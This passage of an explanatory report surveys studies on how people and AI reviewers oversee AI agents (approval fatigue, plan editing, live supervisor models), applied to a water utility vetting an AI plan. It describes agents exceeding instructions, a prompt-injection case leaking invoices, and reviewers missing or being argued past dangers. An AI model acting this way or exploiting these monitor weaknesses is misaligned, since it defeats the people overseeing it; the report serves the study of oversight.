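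The table shows how often each group got the right result on three of the tasks, and on average across all six.

| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Could edit the plan | Could correct actions | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
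| All six tasks | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. Some of the people who could edit the plan fixed the problem by splitting the step. Those who could only correct actions never succeeded, because they couldn't add a step once the agent had started. The water engineers would be in the same position if their contract let them approve or refuse the next stage but not change it.

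Editing tended to make the plans that were already correct worse. Their average quality fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, and people who edited the alarm plan often ended up with the wrong alarms.

The plan for the trip was fine, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. More than three-quarters of these people still ended up with the wrong trip, although they could have caught the mistake by checking the itinerary against the request.

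Neither kind of involvement reliably changed the results across all six tasks. Both made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, people trusted flawed and correct plans equally often, 87% of the time, so their trust didn't indicate whether a plan had a flaw. Some of the trust in flawed plans was reasonable, since one of them still worked in 78% of fully automatic runs. But the currency plan never worked in these groups, and more than 80% of people trusted it. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical layout made them look right.

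The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and the participants risked simulated money. A better agent would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

### Approval fatigue

People who use programming agents may have to answer hundreds of permission requests in a session. They may stop reading the requests closely, a problem called approval fatigue.

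Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this so far. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, its programming agent, in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

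Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. People who got that far may have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster. But the late commands were as dangerous as the early ones, so the agent hadn't earned the extra trust. Fifty harmless requests do make it more likely that the next one is harmless too, but that reasoning would mislead the water engineers, because most of the danger in their plan comes at the end.

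Anthropic published these results to justify letting an automated reviewer take over most approvals. The reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The comparison probably favors the reviewer, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose and, unlike a model, could get bored. Someone protecting a company's live database might read much more carefully. Anthropic seems to agree, since it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves.

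Adding the testers as a second check would have helped little, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through.

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests and 39% of the plans it shows them. This suggests that they think harder about plans, which is encouraging for a utility that wants a few serious reviews instead of many trivial ones. But a high rejection rate doesn't show that people judge plans well. They may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or would have done the job differently, and some participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* edited correct plans even though they were paying attention. The 3% rejection rate for permission requests may not be too low either, since most commands are harmless.

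*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drift over months in a field study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code became 22% less frequent. Yu and colleagues think habit is a more likely explanation than improvement in the agents' work. Reviewers who became more lenient also tended to comment less, and approval rates for code written by people fell over the same period. But the study had no direct measure of the code's quality, so the agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work was sensible.

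Some users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports from interviews that people may keep approving requests because they are tired or behind schedule, so a long record of approvals doesn't show that they trust the agent. One person interviewed had refused several requests, then watched the agent try another way and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusal.

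### Harm that no single step shows

Even an alert reviewer can miss a danger that arises from several steps combined. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. Later the agent asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who has forgotten how the agent made the file.

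Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. They gave each group of 20 a different screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% |
| That, plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24% | 86% |

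Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Spelling out the combined effect seemed to help further, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. Spelling out the effect made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these with each of the last two screens.

These differences would matter to the utility. Suppose its engineers passed sound and unsound plans at the same rates as these volunteers passed safe and unsafe requests. If the utility could leave for free, the staged water plan would be worth about −3 with the first screen and about 9 with the last, which is also its value with the 80% review.

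But the last screen depends on a system that can trace each file back to its sources and work out what sending it would do. For the water plan, the system would have to predict how the new valves, the rerouting and the closed reservoirs would act together in a drought, but nobody knows how they would. Each review could at least show the engineers the town's original instructions and a full record of earlier changes. If those instructions included keeping enough water for fighting fires, someone might notice a series of small pressure reductions, even if each looked harmless.

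Reviewers who understand an action may still allow too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent tried to take 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its instructions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Plain-language requests described what each action would do. People who reviewed every action separately blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. When a model cleared the safest actions and left people to decide on the rest, they blocked 54%.

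A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule told the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. The group blocked only 40% of the agent's excessive actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about.

Yan recruited some of the third group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. The participants may also have thought some of the extra actions were good ideas. Under their rules, 31 people were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them did, although the task hadn't asked for it.

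### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers a more hopeful account of why people stop approving each action. New users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to watching for trouble.

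Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder jobs that need more help, and an agent that doesn't stop to ask gives people more reason to interrupt it. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In the same study, about a third supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% came from people who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The study didn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

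Watching for trouble works better in programming than in most other work because a programmer can run the code and see whether it fails. Anthropic concedes that people may be slower to supervise this way in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

The same study looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. It estimated that 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster, so many jobs contain none and a few contain several.

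The estimate has other weaknesses. A Claude model classified the actions, and it couldn't always tell real ones from tests. It also judged each action separately, so it would have missed cases where several reversible actions add up to something nobody can undo, as the utility's valve replacements could.

Users seem to supervise agents less closely on complex tasks than on simple ones. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier used to detect human involvement sometimes mislabeled actions that had none.

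### Models as live reviewers

A model that reviews actions doesn't get tired, but it still has to recognize a mistake in time and respond correctly. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) separated preventing a failure from explaining it afterward. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where small AI models handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. A program checked the final result exactly, including each refund to the cent.

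In the first test, a reviewing model saw the complete record of a failed job and knew that it had failed. It could choose one step and replace the agent's action there. The researchers then restored the simulation to the moment before that step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent finish the job. They did this five times. They also replayed the agent's own action five times from the same point, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any help. The reviewer's score was the difference between the two success rates:

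Replay score = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one failed job, the agent's email to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. When a reviewer replaced that step, the agent finished the job correctly in all five attempts. With the original step it succeeded once in five, so the reviewer scored 80 points. Another reviewer changed the step before it, a refund. The agent then failed all five times, but it succeeded three times in five when it repeated its own refund, so this reviewer scored −60. Without the replays of the original refund, the change would have looked useless instead of harmful.

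In the second test, models supervised 87 recorded jobs as they unfolded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it, but it could replace only one action per job. It wasn't told whether the job would fail. Without intervention, 62 of the jobs would fail and 25 would succeed. The replay scores in the table are averages over the 62 failing jobs.

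| Model | Replay score afterward | Replay score live | Failing jobs where it stepped in | Successful jobs where it stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

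GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points higher on explaining failures than on preventing them, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. For the other three models tested on both, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Canale and Soulis found that 90% of the steps Sol picked afterward were ones where it could also have stepped in live. Its worse live results therefore aren't explained by the rule that it could step in only before irreversible actions. Sol instead acted early and cautiously when live. In 81% of its live interventions on failing jobs, it made the agent read a document or look up an order, compared with less than half for the other supervisors. The agent then continued and could make the same mistake later. When Sol reviewed a job already known to have failed, it could place its correction where the mistake was. Sol also wrote much less reasoning before each decision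 than the two best supervisors did.

A utility that picks its reviewing model by how well the model explains old failures might therefore pick a poor supervisor. Some of the best live results came from small, cheap models, so the utility could afford to test several.

The table also suggests that noticing trouble was easier than fixing it. The supervisors stepped in on almost every failing job, and most of them left nearly all the successful ones alone, but they raised the success rate on failing jobs by less than half. At a checkpoint, the engineers only need to notice trouble, because they can stop. But replacing an action isn't the same as deciding that a job should end. A supervisor that asks an agent to look up an order may not have judged the job to be failing. Nobody tested what these models would have done if their only choice had been to continue or stop.

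The jobs all had the same kind of setting and mostly involved two kinds of task, and a single model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The failures were also honest mistakes rather than attempts to get past the supervisor. A plan that training had selected for passing reviews might in effect be such an attempt.

Models do less well when the right answer is harder to define. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, took 100 real programming sessions and cut each record off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. They asked eight models to find the decision that the user should check. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 from the original record, on a scale from 0 to 1. Organizing the evidence for them raised most models' scores, but the best score was still only 0.52.

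The automated reviewer in Claude Code had a related weakness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. The reviewer let 17% of them through, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some code hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

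Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from this reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer did worse on this kind of action when Anthropic let it read both the explanations and the output of the agent's tools. If the utility asks a second AI system to review the first stage, it might get a better answer by showing that system the instructions and the meter readings but not the planner's arguments.

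### From short tasks to opaque plans

All the controlled tests used tasks that last minutes or hours and whose right answers the researchers knew, so they could count mistakes. This also means that most participants could have found the right answer by reading more carefully. A tester who approved a dangerous command had probably stopped paying attention, and shorter sessions or clearer requests might have helped. But an engineer who gives the water plan full attention for a month may still not know whether it is sound.

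Unlike the testers, the engineers have a single checkpoint, months to prepare for it, and a town that depends on the result, so there is no reason to expect them to approve the plan without checking it. If their review did let through 86% of unsound plans, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the plan would be worth −14 even if they never stopped a sound one. Fatigue is more likely to matter during the first stage, when the control software changes thousands of settings. If the utility asks an engineer to approve each change, the engineer will soon be as tired as a tester on the fiftieth request, and a dangerous setting could get through long before the formal review.

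People who use programming agents also get quick feedback. They can see when the agent breaks something, undo the change and remember the warning signs. Canale and Soulis could even rerun the same job from the same moment, with and without the reviewer's correction. But nobody can return a town to the week before its reservoirs closed and try again. If the engineers stop the plan, they will probably never learn whether it would have worked, so even a long career of such reviews might not make them much better at them.

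## How should the stages and stopping rules be set?

Engineers who may never become good judges of opaque plans should leave as little as possible to their judgment during the work. Before the work starts, they can settle the order of the steps, where to pause, what results would end the work, and who decides. These precautions all take time or money, and most will sometimes stop a sound plan.

### The order of the work

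The engineers can start by marking every step that they couldn't undo at an acceptable cost and putting a review before each one, since a review held afterward would come too late to prevent damage. Selling the reservoir land is clearly such a step, and scrapping the old valves or overwriting the old control settings may be just as final. Every extra review delays the work, and people who face too many start approving out of habit. Making a step reversible is often easier than reviewing it, as when the engineers save a copy of the old settings before changing them.

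A danger may also enter the plan well before the step where it shows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an AI agent operating ordinary software takes a harmful action, the cause may be overly broad permissions that somebody granted when setting it up. Similarly, a main might burst in the second stage because the utility let the new software open any valve in town during the first. The engineers should therefore review what the software is allowed to control before they switch it on.

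They should then start with the step that lets them learn the most while committing to the least. If the utility fully equipped one district first, it would learn more and commit to less than if it followed the AI system's order, but it would lose the discount for buying all its valves at once and have to send its crews back later.

The two aims can conflict, because a trial that closely resembles the finished network may be harder to undo. In the earlier example, making the review ten percentage points more accurate adds $8 million to the plan's value, and each extra $2 million of exit cost reduces that value by $1 million. The engineers could therefore accept up to $16 million in extra exit cost in return for the more accurate review.

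### Planning by sell-by date

A stopping rule needs something to monitor and a date by which to act. Planners of flood defenses and water supplies have developed a method for choosing both. Their problem is a milder form of the engineers' problem, since they understand their dikes but don't know what the climate will be in 2100.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out the method in ten steps and illustrates it with the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. Planners first describe the system and define success in numbers, such as a water shortage no more than about once in ten years. They compare the present and several possible futures with those targets, then list actions that could close any gap. For the lake, these included storing more water, using it more efficiently and growing drought-tolerant crops.

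In the fourth step, planners estimate when each action would stop meeting the targets. Haasnoot and colleagues call this the action's sell-by date. They expected existing policy to last about 30 years and a slightly higher lake level until 2050 or 2060. A much higher level would work beyond 2100, but would need expensive new infrastructure and harm wildlife.

The planners next join the actions into pathways, so that when one action reaches its sell-by date another takes over. They draw the pathways like a metro map, with stations where they can change lines, and pick a few that suit people with different values. They then decide what to monitor and which readings will trigger the next action. Next they write the plan, which separates what to do now from what to prepare for and what can wait. In the last two steps, they carry out the first actions and start monitoring.

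These maps leave large actions for later, because they may turn out to be unnecessary and planners can usually still take them then. But the trigger for a large action has to come early enough to leave time for building. If the old water network can meet demand until 2045 and a replacement would take eight years to build, the utility has to decide by 2037.

London's flood defenses have followed a plan of this kind, Thames Estuary 2100, since 2012. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, reviews the plan every five years and updates it every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. It must decide the Thames Barrier's future by 2040 and have the chosen option in place by 2070. It monitors ten indicators, including the sea level, the condition of the defenses, how often the barrier operates, and public attitudes to flood risk (Environment Agency, 2021). It is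 also safeguarding land that future defenses may need, according to its *Thames Estuary Asset Management team 2100 programme*.

The first full update tightened the timetable because monitoring had shown that the sea was rising and the defenses were deteriorating faster than before. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the deadline for deciding on the barrier moved from 2050 to 2040, and the deadline for adapting the defenses upstream moved from 2065 to 2050. The two deadlines are connected because the height of the upstream defenses affects how often the barrier has to close. As the sea rises, it has to close more often, which leaves less opportunity to maintain it. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that higher walls upstream would let the agency keep it open on more tides.

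The Thames plan shows that an agency can keep up its reviews for more than a decade and act on them, which many adaptive-management projects never managed. The agency hasn't yet faced the expensive decision, so we don't know whether it will choose well. Its engineers also know what a higher wall does, and their reviews mostly track changes in the estuary, whereas the water engineers have to find out whether their plan itself makes sense.

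To use the method, operators need numerical targets and a fast, simple model of how each action performs. Haasnoot and colleagues had no such model of the lower Rhine, so they relied on experts and earlier studies. Newer modeling then suggested that existing policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. The engineers have no model they trust for the AI system's network, so they can't give it a sell-by date. But they can estimate one for the network they already run and use it to work out how long a trial can last.

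### Finding what the plan takes for granted

A second method starts from a finished plan. RAND, an American research institute, developed it for the United States Army as the Cold War ended and forecasts based on past trends became unreliable. In *Assumption-based planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as a claim about the future that underlies a plan. An assumption is important if, were it false, the plan would have to change significantly. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls such assumptions load-bearing.

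The first of the five steps is to list the important assumptions. In the Army's plan for future warfare, RAND's researchers found 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 unstated. One unstated assumption was that American long-range weapons would work well against the enemy. The second step is to ask which assumptions could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers. To stop experts from simply extending current trends, the researchers asked them to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. Their questions showed which changes they thought could matter.

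Planners then choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. Dewar and colleagues give an example from Shell, which was considering an expensive gas platform that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices might fall if relations with the Soviet Union improved and Western Europe bought more Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore looked for politicians who might open up the country, and identified Mikhail Gorbachev as one of them. A good signpost is unambiguous. It is also hard to fake, which matters if the AI system knows what the engineers are watching.

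The remaining steps produce two kinds of action. Shaping actions try to keep an assumption true or make it fail, whichever is better for the organization. Hedging actions prepare for the assumption to fail, and planners find them by working out what they would do if it already had. If the water plan assumes that the river never falls below a certain level, the utility could negotiate with farmers upstream to help keep the level up, which is shaping, and keep a reservoir in case it falls, which is hedging.

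Outsiders can help with the second step, but finding unstated assumptions usually takes detailed knowledge of the plan. Dewar and colleagues could question the officers who had written the plan they were examining. The engineers can question the AI system, but they can't tell whether its list of assumptions is complete.

However, the definition of an important assumption suggests a test that the engineers can run without understanding the plan. They can list facts about the town that they normally take for granted, such as that power cuts last less than six hours or that two very dry summers never come in a row. For each one, they ask the AI system to plan again as if it were false. If the new plan is very different, the original probably depended on that fact, and the engineers should monitor whether it stays true. They should also ask for several plans without changing any facts, to see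 how much the plans vary anyway. The test takes time and can't reveal an assumption that nobody thinks to question.

### What AI agents already do

Guidance for AI agents increasingly recommends human decisions at a few chosen points instead of approval of every action. Singapore's technology regulator, for example, asks organizations to require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and anything beyond limits the user has set. This is similar to putting reviews before irreversible steps. Guidance also commonly recommends relaxing approvals as an agent proves reliable. That would be bad advice for the water plan, because a perfect record with valves is little reason to skip the review before the reservoirs close.

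*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a system for running AI agents where mistakes are dangerous. The Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California, uses it in its control room. Many agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one, so they can lose track of the goal and give operators few chances to intervene before something goes badly wrong. Osprey writes the complete plan first and shows which steps depend on which. Operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything runs. The system can read data without permission, but a person has to approve any change to the accelerator's controls. It also saves its state, so it can wait for an answer and resume where it stopped.

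The utility could copy most of this. Seeing the whole plan lets the engineers find the irreversible steps, even if they can't judge whether those steps are wise. But accelerator operators know their machine well enough to recognize a bad instruction. People with less knowledge often make a good plan worse when they can edit it, as ordinary users did in *Plan-Then-Execute*.

Most published descriptions of agents leave out much of what the utility would need to know. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) follow an action from the permission that allowed it, through the record and the checkpoint, to its repair and any later complaint. They argue that oversight fails wherever one of these is missing, and they looked for each in 63 public documents, mostly research papers.

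| What the document explains | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| What record it leaves | 37 | 23 |
| Where the checkpoints are | 6 | 40 |
| Whether the checker is independent | 4 | 36 |
| How to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 |
| How affected people can challenge it | 1 | 28 |

One person did most of the classifying, the sample isn't representative, and developers may have safeguards they don't publish. Still, a utility that reads such documents will learn far more about what an agent can do than about how to stop it or repair any damage it causes.

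As the last row suggests, the utility could let the hospital, the fire service or a set number of households call an early review. The engineers could easily overlook this option, but a resident whose taps run dry didn't agree to the plan and takes no part in the reviews. Some early reviews would be false alarms, but the people calling them may notice trouble that no meter records.

### The people at the review

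Someone who approved the first stage may like the plan too much to judge the second fairly, so the utility should have each stage approved by people who did not approve the previous one. The original team can still present the evidence and answer questions. New reviewers need time to learn the project, and a small utility may have to pay another town's engineers to review it. New reviewers could also be harsher than necessary, since nobody will blame them for a plan they cancel.

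Work should continue only if these reviewers agree that it should. Suppose they fail to agree in one review out of ten, regardless of the meter readings. In the earlier example, where the review is right 80% of the time and exit is free, stopping whenever they fail to agree costs the utility 1.9 on average, because it sometimes abandons a promising plan. Continuing instead costs 2.9, because it sometimes finishes a bad one. If exit costs more than 10, continuing becomes the cheaper default, unless an unsound plan is dangerous. If finishing an unsound plan would do damage worth 100, stopping is the better default until the exit cost reaches 60. Work also has to pause at a point where the network can supply the town for as long as the disagreement lasts.

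The reviewers can stop the project only if the utility can afford to restore the old network. The utility should put the contractor's price for that work in a fund that the project's managers can't spend, and keep a crew trained on the old equipment. At 5% interest, reserving 12 costs 0.6 a year.

For each review, the utility should also get a new plan from a source that hasn't seen the first one. Using the same AI system again would add little because, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, a checker that shares a model and its evidence with the original may share its blind spots. The engineers can see where the two plans differ without having to judge the second. If one closes every reservoir and the other keeps the largest, they know what to test in their next trial. The danger is that an untried plan will always look better than one with two years of problems behind it. If the utility switches,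 it should start the new plan with a small trial.

### The water plan, rearranged

Before buying anything, the council asks residents whether they would accept a smaller reserve in return for lower bills. The AI system predicts pressure and leakage, and the engineers write down which readings would end the trial. They then give one district the new valves, software and routes together, and disconnect its reservoir but keep it full. After a year, a panel that had no part in approving the trial decides whether to continue. If the panel approves, the utility converts the rest of the town in the same way. The utility sells the reservoir land only after the network has supplied the town through a dry summer at the pressure the AI system predicted.

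Suppose the trial costs 10 and leaves 90 to pay, as the original first stage did. Its review is right 80% of the time, much more often than an inspection of the valves could be. Restoring one district costs 2, and the year's delay reduces the payoff from a sound plan by 5. The plan is then worth 6, before counting the danger of a drought.

After a good review, there is still a 20% chance that the plan is unsound. Assume that dry summers come one year in ten, and that an unsound network would fail in its first one, doing damage worth 100 if the reservoirs were gone. Keeping the reservoirs usable costs 1 a year, including the delayed income from the land. The average wait for a dry summer is ten years, so keeping them until then costs 10 on average, ignoring interest.

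The engineers could also simulate a drought by cutting the river supply for a few weeks, with crews ready to reconnect the reservoirs. Suppose this test costs 2, detects three-quarters of unsound networks and never fails a sound one.

| When the utility sells the land | Average cost after a good review | Value of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the network is finished | 20 | −4 |
| After an artificial drought | 8.5 | 1.75 |
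| After a real dry summer | 10 | 1 |

The middle figure includes 5 for unsound networks that the test misses and 1.5 for keeping the reservoirs when the test detects one. A cautious council might prefer to wait for a real drought, since the artificial one saves little and leaves a 5% chance of selling a reserve the town needs.

Each year, the engineers can decide whether to keep the reservoirs by comparing the upkeep with the loss they expect to avoid:

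Keep them if yearly upkeep < chance of a dry summer × chance that the network fails × damage

Here the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2, so the reservoirs are worth keeping at an upkeep of 1 a year. If upkeep were 1.5, the utility should still keep them once it had built the network, but it should not have started the project, because waiting for a dry summer is worthwhile only if upkeep is below 1.2.

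The answer doesn't change as wet years pass. But there is a 35% chance that ten years will go by without a dry summer, and by then a council short of money may see only two disused lakes on valuable land. The utility could ask for a legal restriction on the sale until the network passes the test. The restriction would make the stopping rule much harder for a later council to ignore, though the utility would lose some freedom if a better use for the land came along.

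### When to refuse

If a sound plan and an unsound one would look the same until the irreversible step, the stages only spread out the payments, and the utility has to judge the plan as a whole. In the original example, it would need to believe that the plan had at least a 62.5% chance of being sound, and engineers who can't justify that figure should refuse.

The engineers should also refuse if leaving would be too expensive, which means an exit cost of 18 or more with the original first stage and a review that is right 80% of the time. If nobody will quote a firm price for restoring the old network, or only the AI system knows how to restore it, they should refuse until a rehearsal in one district succeeds.

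Some losses are too large to average against gains. Suppose the council will accept no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the town without water. If the plan starts with even odds of being sound, a favorable result from a review that is right 80% of the time still leaves a one-in-five chance that it is unsound. Reaching one in a thousand would take five favorable reviews in a row with independent errors, and the errors are unlikely to be independent when the reviews examine the same network with the same meters. Even if they were, a sound plan would pass all five reviews only about a third of the time.

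The utility may be able to refuse only the dangerous part. It could ask the AI system for a plan that keeps the reservoirs permanently, and check whether the remaining benefits justify the cost. If the whole design depends on closing them, the engineers should reject the plan and record what would change their minds, such as results from another town that closed its reservoirs and came through a drought. They should also start repairing the old mains, so that a burst doesn't rush them into a worse plan.
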